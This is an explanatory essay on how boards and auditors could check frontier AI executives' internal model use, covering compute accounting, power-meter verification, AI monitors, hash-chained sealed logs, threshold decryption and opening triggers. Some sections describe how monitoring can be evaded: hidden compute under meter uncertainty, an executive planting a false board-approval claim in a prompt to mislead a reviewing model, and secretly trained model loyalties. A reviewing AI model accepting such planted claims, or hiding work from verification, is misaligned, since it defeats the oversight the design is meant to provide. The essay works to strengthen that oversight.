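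The European Union's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and Kwon and Casper conclude that most models in serious internal use would fall within it. The exception for systems built solely for scientific research is narrow, and they do not think it covers using AI to speed up commercial development. There may still be questions about whether the Act applies to a model used only in a San Francisco office, outside the EU. The code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply, and signatories are expected to assess risks across a model's whole life. Meta declined to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it.

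European officials would also see less of an internal model than of a public one. Developers must give them detailed reports on a model's capabilities only when they place it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, officials mainly receive a high-level description of its safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents. The code does require a fresh assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through access to more tools or more inference compute. If a chief executive connected a model to the staff's e-mail and gave it a thousand more chips, that would arguably be a material change, but the company decides whether it is.

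Washington has considered going further. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that would require developers to tell the government how they use AI to build new models. The disclosures would help officials see how fast agents are replacing researchers, but would not show what any one person had asked the agents to do.

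### Auditing procedures or auditing people

The case that these arrangements suffice is stronger when they are considered together. Suppose Anthropic's chief executive orders an engineer to exempt the chief executive's account from logging. The engineer tells METR's team, which asks the company for a list of exempt accounts. If the company refuses, METR can publish that it asked. The board committee promised under the Accord also receives the engineer's report, and the trust chose most of the directors who could act on it. The attorney general can compare the exemption with the company's public statements. Some version of each step exists today, and none requires anyone to read the chief executive's prompts.

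Most auditing examines procedures. Financial auditors, for example, are not expected to follow the finance chief around. An auditor who examines procedures can also find the most blatant form of override, a standing exemption, with little effort.

An auditor has to ask specifically whether the chief executive's account is monitored. A developer that monitors 2,999 of its 3,000 internal accounts can truthfully report coverage of more than 99.9 percent, even if the one it leaves out is the chief executive's. An auditor who samples accounts at random will probably miss that account, just as random phone checks at a bank would probably miss any one managing director.

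The counterargument is that outside reviewers could miss abuse even by a chief executive who has no exemption from monitoring. In a hypothetical case, the software logs her account like everyone else's, the alerts work, and the company's published description of its monitoring is accurate. One evening she has agents go through employees' messages, and the analyst who sees the alert the next morning assumes she had a reason. METR's team, OpenAI's assessors, the Accord's auditor and the officials in Sacramento could each examine the procedures and find that they worked as designed. The only evidence of abuse is in what she typed, and none of these reviewers has a stated duty to read it.

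The present checks therefore seem adequate for detecting whether a leader has been exempted from the rules, at least at a company whose staff feel free to talk to outsiders. They are much weaker against a leader who follows the logging rules but relies on nobody daring to question what the log contains. They are weaker still at Meta and xAI, because a reviewer who did question it would have to report to a board that the founder can replace.

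## How an audit of executives' model use could work

Financial auditors check for management override even when they suspect no one, and a reviewer of AI executives' model use could do the same. The reviewer would need the right to read what the chief executive typed into the model, and enough independence to ask about it. No auditing standard covers such a review, so any way of adapting the standard procedures to it is only a proposal.

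### Sessions, purposes and exemptions

Each of the three procedures that auditors use against override has a rough equivalent for a frontier model:

| Financial audit | Audit of model use | What the reviewer asks |
|---|---|---|
| Journal entries | Sessions with powers most employees lack, and changes to access or logging | Who did this, who approved it, and what supports the reason given? |
| Accounting estimates | The stated purposes of computing power | Did earlier projects use it for what executives said? |
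| Significant unusual transactions | Special model versions and exemptions | Why did the company need this, and does it still? |

Like a journal entry, a session leaves a dated record under someone's name. The reviewer would select sessions with a helpful-only model, and sessions whose agents could open employees' messages or customers' conversations. She would also read every change to an executive's permissions or logging, since there should be few. Suppose someone turns off logging for an account at 21:10 and turns it back on at 23:40. The usage log would be empty for that period, but the settings history would show both changes, and she could ask about them.

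Suppose the chief executive's office reserves 50,000 accelerator-hours (hours on the specialised chips that run AI models) for safety tests in a quarter, but the test records account for only 30,000. Failed runs and delays may explain the rest, and one shortfall means little. But if other teams usually account for 90 percent of their reservations and her office accounts for 60 percent every quarter, the reviewer has reason to check what else ran on the reserved chips.

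An exemption from logging may last longer than the reason for it. A company might stop logging the chief executive's sessions in March because she is negotiating an acquisition. If the deal collapses in May and the exemption is still in place in October, it no longer has a business purpose, whether or not anyone kept it deliberately.

Materiality is the concept from financial auditing that applies least well to model use. A financial auditor can ignore small sums, but an executive can do serious harm in a session that costs a few cents, for instance by asking how to identify the employee who complained about her. The reviewer therefore can't judge which sessions matter by how much computing power they used.

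### Comparing the log with the hardware

The reviewer must also check that the log is complete, as an auditor does with a list of journal entries. The hardware that runs the model is a second source of records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) defines "compute accounting" as estimating how much computing power a customer's workloads consumed on a particular cluster. One method multiplies the hardware's speed by the time it was in use.

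Take a cluster of 1,000 accelerators that can each perform 10^15 operations a second. In practice they spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume 30 percent utilisation, the share of peak speed that goes into useful work. Assume also that the model needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token, which is about right if it uses 100 billion parameters for each one. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the cluster can process:

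1,000 × 10^15 × 86,400 × 0.30 ÷ (2 × 10^11) ≈ 1.3 × 10^11 tokens a day

If the log for that day contains 125 billion tokens, the result depends on the assumed utilisation:

| Assumed utilisation | Tokens the hardware could have processed | Missing from the log |
|---|---|---|
| 27 percent | 117 billion | None, and the log is 8 billion too high |
| 29 percent | 125 billion | Almost none |
| 30 percent | 130 billion | 5 billion |
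| 33 percent | 143 billion | 18 billion |

If the log shows too much use, either the assumption is wrong or somebody has added sessions that never took place. Either an honest company or one that hides a good deal of use could produce the other rows.

Real utilisation is hard to estimate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) puts it between below 1 percent and about 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. A reviewer can get a much more accurate estimate by running a known workload on the company's own cluster, but an error of a few tenths of a percentage point would still matter. If 300 agents each wrote 50 tokens a second all day, they would produce 1.3 billion tokens, or 1 percent of the cluster's daily capacity. Utilisation of 30.3 percent instead of 30 would account for all of them. A single session of a million tokens would use less than one part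 in 100,000 of that capacity.

She could assume high utilisation, an option *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes, so that a company can't gain hidden capacity by running its chips more efficiently than expected. But then an honest company may be unable to account for all its chips. If she assumed 33 percent, the company in the example would have to explain 18 billion tokens that may never have existed.

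The method was designed for much larger violations. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a data-centre operator would argue that too few unverified operations remain to carry out a violation, such as a forbidden training run. That argument is convincing for a project that needs thousands of chips for months, but it cannot rule out that an executive asked a model about her directors, because the unverified capacity will always be enough for such a question.

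The comparison is still worth making because it could reveal a cluster that nobody logs or a large number of diverted agents. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes receipts for individual workloads that should add up to a data centre's total capacity. To find small gaps, the reviewer would do better to match individual requests in the usage log against the record kept by the software that assigns work to the chips. A request that appears only in the software's record needs an explanation, even if it used only 500 tokens. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), which is about billing, describes a system that ties metered usage to the model and run that produced it. The reviewer needs the same link, and the chief executive's staff must not be able to edit both records.

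### Power meters and repeated sessions

A meter on the power cable gives the reviewer evidence that doesn't pass through the company's software. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much work an operator could hide from such a meter. The operator can hide work because it is uncertain how much energy an operation needs, which varies with the numbers being multiplied, the voltage and the number format.

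To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a company declares 100 operations, and an honest operation costs between 0.9 and 1.1 joules. The verifier has to accept any total up to 110 joules. A company that does the declared work for 90 joules has 20 left, and if hidden operations cost 0.5 joules each, it can perform 40 of them unnoticed. Uncertainty about cooling and idle power adds more. In general:

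hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of cost per operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest cost of a hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. On NVIDIA A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that in the worst case the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. Under the strictest conditions, which include letting the verifier repeat the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059 times capacity.

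Even that would be a lot of use by one person. On the cluster of 1,000 accelerators, 5.9 percent of peak capacity is about 25 billion tokens a day. Fortune (2026) reported that the heaviest AI user at Meta went through 281 billion tokens in 30 days, or about 9.4 billion a day. However, the calculation assumes an adversary who controls every chip's clocks, number formats and idle states. A chief executive would need engineers to arrange this, and those engineers would be witnesses.

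Meters can also fail without anyone cheating. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a monitor that learns the electrical patterns of declared work and flags anything else. If the inspectors left one kind of declared work out of those patterns but used it to set the alarm threshold, the threshold rose and the monitor missed hidden training. The monitor also accepted hidden training as normal if it was already running while the inspectors recorded their reference. A reviewer who sets a baseline for normal use while abuse is under way could make the same mistake.

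Even if the log is complete, someone may have altered the sessions in it. The reviewer can test for this by reperformance, which means repeating a procedure and comparing the results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting a model's exact output on several generations of NVIDIA chips, without modifying the software that runs the model. If the reviewer reruns a logged prompt with the same model and settings and gets a different answer from the one in the log, the record may be false, or the executive may have used another version of the model. Reperformance can't uncover a session that is missing from the log.

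### Five improper sessions among 2,000

Suppose a developer's senior executives have 2,000 logged sessions in a quarter, and five are improper. A reviewer who reads 100 at random has about a 23 percent chance of including at least one of the five. For a 90 percent chance, she would have to read roughly 740. If only one session were improper, she would have to read 1,800 for the same 90 percent chance.

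Reviewing 740 sessions at 15 minutes each takes 185 hours, or more than four and a half working weeks. Sessions in which agents worked all night would take longer. Random sampling is good for estimating how common a problem is, but a board wants to know whether a serious abuse happened at all, and serious abuses are probably rare.

She could instead choose sessions by risk. Suppose filters for helpful-only models, access to staff messages and unusual exemptions select 200 sessions, including four of the five improper ones. If she reads all 200 and recognises improper use when she sees it, she will find those four. A random sample of 200 would give her a 41 percent chance of including at least one of the five.

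The executive may know the filters, though. The fifth session might be a conversation with an ordinary model on a weekday morning, in which she pastes in a few messages and asks who probably wrote an anonymous complaint. Filters depend on features such as the time and the tools used, and only the words of this session are suspicious. If the reviewer also draws 100 of the remaining 1,800 sessions at random, the reviewer has less than a 6 percent chance of finding it.

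### A model that reads every session

A developer could have another model read executives' transcripts in full, running it locally so that no information leaves the site. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests this arrangement for reviewing system logs and usage statistics to find disguised workloads.

Suppose the reviewing model flags 80 percent of improper sessions and wrongly flags 2 percent of proper ones. On average it would flag four of the five improper sessions and about 40 of the other 1,995. A person would read those 44 sessions in 11 hours, and one in 11 would be improper. This is far better than sampling, but both error rates are hypothetical. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers report what fraction of known bad behaviour their AI monitors flag and how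 often the monitors raise false alarms. A board told only that "AI reviews every session" can't tell how well the review works.

The model's errors probably aren't independent, because an executive who describes a search for a whistleblower as preparation for a lawsuit may fool the model every time she uses that description. The chance that it misses all five sessions is therefore probably higher than the roughly three in 10,000 that independent errors would give. She can also address the reviewer directly by writing in her prompt that the board has approved the work. The reviewing model might follow this as an instruction or accept it as a fact, so it should treat everything in the transcript as evidence, and a person should check any claim of approval with the board.

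If the developer's leaders had trained a secret loyalty into their models, a reviewing model from the same family might share it. A model from another company is less likely to have it, but the developer would have to run that model on its own premises or send a competitor its chief executive's private conversations. Whoever writes the reviewing model's instructions can also make it useless by defining misconduct too narrowly, so the chief executive's staff should not write them.

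The reviewer can measure some of these errors by planting fictitious sessions, including some written by people who know how executives talk and try to evade detection. Thirty such tests are only a modest start, because a model that misses one improper session in ten would still flag all 30 about 4 percent of the time. A perfect score therefore would not prove that the model misses fewer than one in ten.

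False alarms cause a different kind of harm. After reading 40 innocent sessions about acquisitions and dismissals, a reviewer may stop taking the flags seriously, as some of Anthropic's human reviewers did with warnings about flawed training tasks. She will also have learned a lot of confidential information needlessly.

One advantage of AI review is that a developer can repeat it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends rereading old logs whenever the classifier improves. An executive who can evade this year's model doesn't know what a model two years later will detect, and that uncertainty may deter her if the company keeps the transcripts.

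### Internal audit, an outside firm or the board's own reviewer

Large companies often have an internal audit department, which checks governance and controls and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how to adapt one to a frontier developer. It divides the department's work into three levels. Audits of models examine dangerous capabilities and refusals, audits of systems examine access controls, logging and monitoring, and audits of governance examine who may decide what. The paper lists "override controls" under governance.

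A review of executives' use needs both of the last two. Auditors can check governance cheaply through interviews and documents, but Gomez and colleagues warn that the results may not match the actual state of the systems. They cite Equifax, the credit-reporting company, which had documented risk registers and incident policies but failed to fix known weaknesses before its 2017 breach. Similarly, the minutes may record that the board approved no exemptions while the logging software contains three.

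Internal auditors usually plan their work by ranking risks, which could be a mistake when auditing executives' model use. In an illustrative list of risks by Gomez and colleagues, misuse of an unreleased model inside the company scores 8, compared with 15 for theft of the model by a foreign state, and has no date of last assessment. Many auditors would probably rank the risks similarly. They typically review high-risk areas every year and low-risk areas every two to three years. A developer's board could instead include executives' use in every annual plan, whatever its ranking, as financial auditors do with management override.

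The choice of reviewer involves a trade-off between knowledge and independence:

| Reviewer | Main strength | Main weakness against a chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Knows the systems and can work inside the company's security | Auditors hope for careers in a company she runs |
| Outside firm | Brings audit experience and works for other clients too | May see only what the company shares, and may want to sell it other services |
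| Reviewer appointed by the board | Answers to directors and can do one narrow job | May lack technical skill, and depends on directors staying independent |

Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists. This is sensible for most AI risks, partly because it limits how many outsiders see dangerous technical material. They note that access to the most sensitive items could be limited to the chief audit executive alone. Applying that limit to the chief executive's sessions would put all the pressure on one employee.

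A better division of work would have internal audit check that the log is complete for everyone, including executives. A reviewer appointed by the independent directors would then read the executives' flagged sessions, with an outside lawyer separating genuine legal advice from everything else. Once a year, an outside firm could use planted sessions to test both internal audit and the reviewer. Only the independent directors should be able to set the reviewer's pay or dismiss them. This would be expensive for a start-up, but a company that spends billions on chips could easily afford it.

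The reviewer should report to the independent directors without first showing the chief executive a draft. If the company withholds sessions, the reviewer would, under Gomez and colleagues' approach, give only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion. Directors should also get regular figures, even when the reviewer finds nothing wrong. Delaney and colleagues suggest reporting how many people have each level of access, how many can use versions with reduced safety filters, and whether the company logs all interactions. They would send such details to regulators in a confidential annex, because a malicious insider could exploit them. A board could ask for the same figures by rank, so that it would notice an executive whose use isn't logged.

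None of these reviewers is secure at a company whose founder can replace the directors. Gomez and colleagues relay a concern from earlier research that internal audit may struggle to stay independent in founder-led organisations. An outside firm can at least resign without its staff losing their jobs, because its other clients will still pay it.

### Assistants, personal accounts and rival models

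When an executive has an assistant run a search for her, the log shows only the assistant's name. The reviewer should therefore include in the audit anyone who regularly uses the model for an executive, and the log should have a field for the person who requested the work. An assistant could leave that field blank or lie, but he would be taking a personal risk for his boss. The reviewer can also interview assistants privately, away from the people who set their pay.

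AI assistants can also make it harder to trace model use to an executive. Exame's *Meta transforma uso de IA em disputa interna por produtividade entre funcionários* (2026) reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Mark Zuckerberg had developed a personal assistant to take over some of his tasks. Nothing in the article suggests misuse. But if an executive's assistant starts a dozen agents under a shared account, the reviewer can connect them to her only if every session, back to the original request, records which session or person started it.

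Meta's experience shows that token counts give only limited information about AI use. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes a report that an employee used company data on more than 85,000 colleagues to rank the 250 heaviest AI users. Fortune reported that neither Zuckerberg nor the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, was among them. Their absence doesn't show what either man used AI for, or whether the ranking credited him with work his assistants did. High counts can be misleading too. According to Clubic's *Chez Meta, les employés préféraient l'IA d'un concurrent*, some employees left agents running idle for hours to climb the ranking.

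Meta's engineers also heavily used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A company that pays for such accounts can usually ask the provider for records of their use, and the reviewer should treat those records like sessions with the company's own models. She can't review an executive's use of an account the executive pays for personally, or of a freely available model run on a private computer. The company can prohibit business use of both, but some senior staff will ignore the rule, as the banks found with WhatsApp.

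The gap is limited because an outside model can't open the company's files unless someone gives it access. To have a rival's model search 100,000 staff messages, an executive would first have to export them, and the company can log that export and ask her why. If she only describes a dissenting director and asks how to get rid of him, nothing passes through the company's systems, but she could also have asked a friend the same question.

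## Sealed, tamper-evident logs opened only on defined triggers

A reviewer who reads executives' flagged sessions every quarter will see a lot of confidential business unrelated to misuse. A developer could reduce this by encrypting every session and letting people read it only after events the company has defined in advance, such as a credible complaint. The log would be sealed, meaning no single person could decrypt it, and tamper-evident, meaning outsiders could detect later changes. No person would ever read most sessions, so the company would give up some chance of discovering abuse in return for confidentiality.

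The design has six steps:

1. Capture: the servers that run the model record each session's prompts, outputs, tools and account.
2. Commit: software computes a short fingerprint of the record and sends it to outsiders, who keep it.
3. Seal: the software encrypts the record so that no one person can decrypt it.
4. Trigger: someone outside management confirms that one of the defined events has occurred.
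5. Open: several key holders together decrypt the sessions connected with that event, and no others.
6. Report: a reviewer reads those sessions and tells the independent directors what they contain.

In practice, committing and sealing overlap. The software should encrypt a session and compute the fingerprint from the encrypted version, so that outsiders can check the log without reading it.

### Altering one entry in a hash chain

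The fingerprints come from a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || m_i)

Here m_i is the new entry, h_(i-1) is the previous fingerprint, || means joining the two end to end, and H is the hash function. Imagine that a chief executive has agents look for the author of an anonymous complaint, and that an engineer later changes the second entry to read "agents search news articles". The fingerprints below are invented and cut to four characters:

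| Entry | Original content | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21:02, chief executive opens a helpful-only model | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 21:05, agents search staff messages for the complaint's author | b27c | 90de |
| 3 | 21:31, agents return three names | 61d8 | e415 |
| 4 | 21:33, session ends | 0c9b | 7a32 |

The engineer did not edit entries 3 and 4, but their fingerprints change because each calculation includes the previous fingerprint. If he leaves the old fingerprints in place, anyone who recomputes the chain will get 90de for entry 2 instead of b27c. If he replaces all three, the chain is consistent again, and only someone who kept a copy of 0c9b can tell it is false. A hash chain that stays inside the company does not protect against a person who controls the company's computers.

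*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, late 1990s) uses a hash chain to protect the log of a machine that an attacker might capture. After each entry, the machine replaces its secret key with a hash of that key and erases the old one. An attacker who seizes the machine at 15:00 can't read the morning's entries or forge replacements, because the machine no longer has the keys for them. Cryptography can't stop the attacker from deleting those entries, but it can ensure that a trusted computer elsewhere detects the loss when the two machines next communicate.

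The trusted computer knows the starting key and can work out all the later ones, so whoever controls it can read everything. At an AI developer, it can't be a computer the chief executive controls.

### Why 20 hashes are enough for a million entries

Checking a plain chain is slow because, to prove that it contains a particular session, the company has to supply data for everything recorded afterwards. In 2009 Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that proving a random event was in a log of 80 million events might take 800 megabytes with a chain. Their prototype needed 3 kilobytes because it used a Merkle tree.

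A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs. With eight sessions, the software hashes each session, combines the eight hashes into four, the four into two, and the two into a single "root". To prove that session 4 is in the log, the company supplies that session and three hashes: the hash of session 3, the combined hash of sessions 1 and 2, and the combined hash of sessions 5 to 8. The investigator hashes session 4, combines that hash with each of the three in turn, and compares the final hash with the root she already has. If they match, session 4 was in the log when the company committed to that root.

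Doubling the number of sessions adds one hash to the proof, so a log of about a million (2^20) sessions needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes. The investigator can verify the session without reading any of the others.

The company must also prove that it has not rewritten old entries. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines a "consistency proof", which shows that today's log is yesterday's log with new entries added at the end. The proof needs at most 21 hashes for a log of a million entries, so an outsider could check every new root quickly.

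Computing power is not a serious obstacle to tamper-evident logging. Crosby and Wallach's prototype logged 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, or about 151 million a day, far more than any company's senior executives could produce by typing.

### Outside witnesses and Certificate Transparency

A dishonest company could keep two logs and show a complete one to its auditor and an edited one to its directors. Each log would pass every test if checked alone. Outsiders can detect this only by comparing the logs' roots, so the design needs witnesses to receive each new root, check that it extends the last one, and sign it.

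If there are five witnesses and directors accept a root only when three have signed it, two conflicting logs would need six signatures. At least one witness would therefore have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. The technical specification *tlog cosignature* uses such a quorum against what engineers call split-view attacks.

Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* says that witnesses don't judge what a log contains. They see little more than its name, its root hash and the number of entries. A university, an audit firm or even a competitor could therefore be a witness without learning what the chief executive typed. A competitor might learn something from a sudden rise in the number of entries, but the company could hide such rises by adding blank entries.

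Witnesses need to receive new roots often, because the company can change a session's record undetected until it has sent the session's root outside the company. Crosby and Wallach also assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible, and point out that tampering will go undetected if nobody examines the log.

The working precedent is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. In August 2011 someone used a false certificate for google.com against users in Iran. According to Laurie, in *Certificate Transparency*, it came from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority (a company that issues certificates) that had known for more than a month that intruders had breached its systems. Investigators found at least 531 fraudulent certificates but may never know the final count, because DigiNotar's records were incomplete.

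Public logs let website owners look for certificates issued for their sites that they never requested. According to a timeline by Transparency.dev, the logs exposed backdated certificates from one authority, WoSign, and thousands of improper ones from another, Symantec. The major browser and software companies eventually stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. Authorities can't easily avoid the logs because Chrome, Safari and Firefox require them, according to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*.

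An AI developer could copy this last feature by configuring its servers to run a model session only after they receive a signed receipt from the log. Engineers with enough authority could still remove this requirement.

The precedent is weaker in two ways. Employees can't check a sealed log to see whether the chief executive has searched their messages, so the log loses the many volunteers who make public logs effective. Laurie and colleagues also concede that their protocol does not by itself solve split views and that it treats each log as a trusted third party. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda describes newer logs that protect better against split views and are run by the same organisation that produces the entries. An AI developer would also do both, so it should follow the newer designs.

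### Five key holders, any three of whom can open the log

Anyone who held the whole decryption key could read every session. Threshold decryption divides the key among several people so that a set number of them must act together to use it.

The arithmetic works because it takes three points to determine a parabola. If the secret is 7, a computer can hide it in the curve y = 7 + 3x + 2x², where 7 is the height at x = 0. The five holders receive the heights at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Holders 1, 3 and 4 can recover the secret as (2 × 12) − (2 × 34) + 51 = 7. Two holders alone can draw a parabola through their points for any secret, so they cannot tell which secret is correct. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a share reveals nothing, and they can create the shares without any one computer ever having the whole key.

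The holders can also open a session without reassembling the key. Each applies their share to the encrypted session and hands over the result, and any three results decrypt that session but no other.

A chief executive who controls two of the five holders needs a third to open the log, so she can't use it on her own to read what her rivals inside the company have asked the model. She can block an opening only if at least one of the other three holders also refuses to take part.

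Controlling two of the five holders still helps her considerably. If each honest holder has a 90 percent chance of being available and willing, five honest holders will produce the three needed to open the log about 99 percent of the time. If she controls two, all three of the others must cooperate, and the chance falls to about 73 percent (0.9³). A group of seven in which any four can open the log would do better. If she controlled two of the seven, the other five would produce four willing holders about 92 percent of the time, and she would need two more allies to open the log or block its opening.

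Key holders can also block access by accident. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of cryptography experts, had to void its own election. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the association had divided the key among three trustees and required all three to decrypt the result, so that no two could collude, but one had irretrievably lost his share. The association reran the vote and required only two of the three trustees to decrypt the result. Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* reports that it also promised clearer written procedures for the trustees.

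A company cannot recreate a year of executives' sessions the way a society can rerun an election, so key holders should practise by opening a dummy session every few months. The company should also let them replace a lost key share while at least three good ones remain.

Who holds the shares matters more than the arithmetic. Five vice-presidents would give no protection against their boss. A better group might be an independent director, a partner at an outside audit firm, a retired judge, a university cryptographer and someone the staff elect. Holders may face threats or bribes, so they need some of the protections that Delaney and colleagues want developers to describe for their employees, such as training in how to resist coercion and a confidential way to report it.

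### Five triggers and who decides

A company that could open the log whenever directors felt uneasy would have gained little by sealing it. It would need to write down the triggers beforehand, with a named decision-maker and a limited scope for each. One possible set is:

| Trigger | Who decides that it has occurred | What the holders open |
|---|---|---|
| A substantiated complaint | An outside referee, such as a retired judge who holds no key | Sessions that match the complaint |
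| An unexplained compute gap | An outside audit firm, using a margin fixed in advance | Executives' sessions and settings changes around the gap |
| A disabled logger | The witnesses, when new roots stop arriving | The same, for a day before and after |
| A court order | The court | Whatever the order specifies |
| A random draw | Nobody, because the numbers come from a public lottery | The sessions drawn |

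The complaint trigger is circular if "substantiated" means proven, because the complainant needs the evidence in the log to get the log opened. If any accusation is enough, a single anonymous message will unseal months of conversations. The referee could instead ask for first-hand knowledge or a supporting document. An engineer who saw the chief executive's agents open the staff message archive would qualify, but someone who had only heard a rumour would not. The holders of the log could first check the times, tools and accounts it records, and decrypt the text only if these fit the complaint.

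A compute gap is much harder to define, because estimates of how much work the hardware did are imprecise. Suppose unexplained use in an honest company follows a bell curve from day to day, with a standard deviation of 1 percent of capacity, and the trigger fires at three standard deviations above the average. If the days are independent, the company has about a 39 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A secret project that used 1 percent of capacity every day for a month would have only about an even chance of setting off the trigger.

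Opening the log after a gap may also reveal very little, since the gap suggests that the important sessions are missing. The reviewer would learn more from the software that assigns work to the chips and from the engineers on duty that night. She might still find signs of preparation in the log, such as a question the previous afternoon about how to run a model on an unmonitored cluster.

A disabled logger has the same drawback but is easy to detect. The software could add a blank entry every minute, even when nobody is using the model, so that any gap would be noticeable. The company would tell witnesses about planned maintenance in advance. Someone who wanted to read the chief executive's sessions might crash the logger deliberately, which is a good reason to open only a short period of the logs.

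A court with jurisdiction can demand the records whatever the company's policy says, so the court-order trigger isn't optional. The court may also ask for far more than the other triggers would release. The company should tell its executives this at the start.

The random draw is the only trigger that does not depend on somebody first noticing a problem. It must take place after the witnesses have signed the relevant root, or the company could remove a session after learning that it had been drawn. If the holders open 1 percent of sessions, an executive who misuses the model once a week has about a 41 percent chance of having at least one of those sessions opened within a year. For someone who misuses it only once, the chance is 1 percent. The draw is weak against a single serious abuse, but it gives the holders regular practice, and being drawn does not imply suspicion.

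A developer could add a sixth trigger by having a model read each session before the software seals it and alert the referee to apparent misuse. This would cover more sessions than the draw, but the model could miss misuse or raise false alarms. Stix and colleagues outline a similar design, in which technical monitors detect breaches of a company's internal usage policy and trigger a response, and an oversight board regularly audits access permissions, especially after near misses. They leave the details to later research, and their board reviews usage daily instead of leaving it sealed.

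The referee should decide whether a trigger has occurred, and the holders should check only that the referee has signed an order and kept within its scope. If holders also judged the merits, three reluctant holders could block every inquiry. The referee needs a fixed term and protection from dismissal. A deputy should take over any decision the referee has not made within, say, two weeks.

After an opening, the reviewer should report in writing to all the independent directors at the same time, so that no director can use the findings privately. The executive should get a chance to respond once the evidence is safe. The log should also record each opening, including the trigger, the holders who took part and the sessions they decrypted, so that three holders can't read it secretly.

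### Sessions that never entered the log

Cryptography protects entries already in the log, but it cannot reveal a session that the software never recorded. Schneier and Kelsey say that an attacker who captures the logging machine controls what it writes from then on. Travis H. (2006), in the mailing-list post *Interesting bit of a quote*, passes on Kelsey's later warning that such logs work only if the logging machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

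This limit matters more at an AI developer than in their examples. They assume the machine works properly for a while before an attacker takes it over, and they protect the entries made before then. A chief executive may have authority over the machine from the day engineers install it. If she has the engineers leave out her account, the hashes will still be correct and the witnesses will still sign, but the log will hold intact records of everyone's use except hers. She could also have them add sessions that never happened.

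The company therefore has to protect the capture step by other means. It can compare the log with the hardware's records, and Anthropic's signing of its internal token traffic could help show that the recorded outputs are genuine. An independent tester can run test sessions from an executive's account and check that they appear in the log. None of these measures would detect a chief executive using a rival's model on her own laptop.

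Certificate Transparency logs also miss any certificate that an authority keeps out of them, but they have a better remedy. The major browsers reject unlogged certificates, so a certificate left out is nearly useless. Leaving an executive's question out of a log doesn't make the model's answer any less useful to the executive.

### Trade secrets, legal privilege and privacy

Executives' sessions may contain unreleased research, source code and acquisition plans, which a developer has good reason to keep from outsiders. Sealing the logs addresses most of this concern. The encrypted log can stay on the company's premises, the witnesses get only fingerprints, and a reviewer can read opened sessions there without taking copies. But if a trigger opens a session about the next model's design, at least one outsider will read it. A company that already shows outside auditors its unpublished accounts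 should be able to tolerate that.

A chief executive who asks a model about a lawsuit may create a legally privileged record, and the company could lose the privilege by showing that record to the wrong person. Schneier and Kelsey's design offers a possible solution. It gives every entry a type and derives the entry's encryption key partly from that type, so a reader can receive keys for some types and not others. A developer could label legal sessions as a separate type and give their keys only to an outside lawyer.

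An executive could then hide a session by wrongly marking it as legal, because the reviewer would never see it. The outside lawyer should check a random sample of labelled sessions, and directors should see how many each executive has. If the legal share of an executive's sessions rose from 5 percent to 60 percent in a year without any major case, somebody should ask why.

The strongest privacy objection is that executives may ask a model about an illness or a divorce. Their sessions also contain information about employees who never agreed to a permanent record. A company can give executives a separate account for personal matters, with no access to internal systems or special models, and exclude it from the log. It can also delete old sessions. Crosby and Wallach designed their log so that the operator can remove expired entries and still prove that it removed nothing else.

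If misuse of a model took as long to discover as the executive frauds in ACFE's survey, typically 23 months, deleting sessions after one year would often destroy the evidence before anyone looked for it. Three years seems a reasonable minimum retention period, even though it means keeping three years of private remarks.

Executives may also respond by using the model less, or by moving sensitive questions to a personal account, as the bankers did with WhatsApp. A sealed log would probably cause some of this, but it should cause less than a reviewer who reads sessions every quarter.

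### The argument of *Keys Under Doormats*

A record of everything a chief executive has asked a frontier model would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service or a competitor. The best-known case against building such stores is *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). Schneier, who had helped design the early secure log, was one of the 15 computer scientists and security experts who wrote it. The paper opposes laws that would guarantee police access to encrypted communications, including through key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key.

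They argued that escrow creates a concentrated target. An organisation that holds the keys may have a malicious insider or careless security, and an attacker who steals the keys gets the same access as the police. Escrow also prevents forward secrecy, the practice of deleting each key after use so that a later theft can't expose earlier messages. Adding escrow makes a system more complex and therefore more likely to have flaws.

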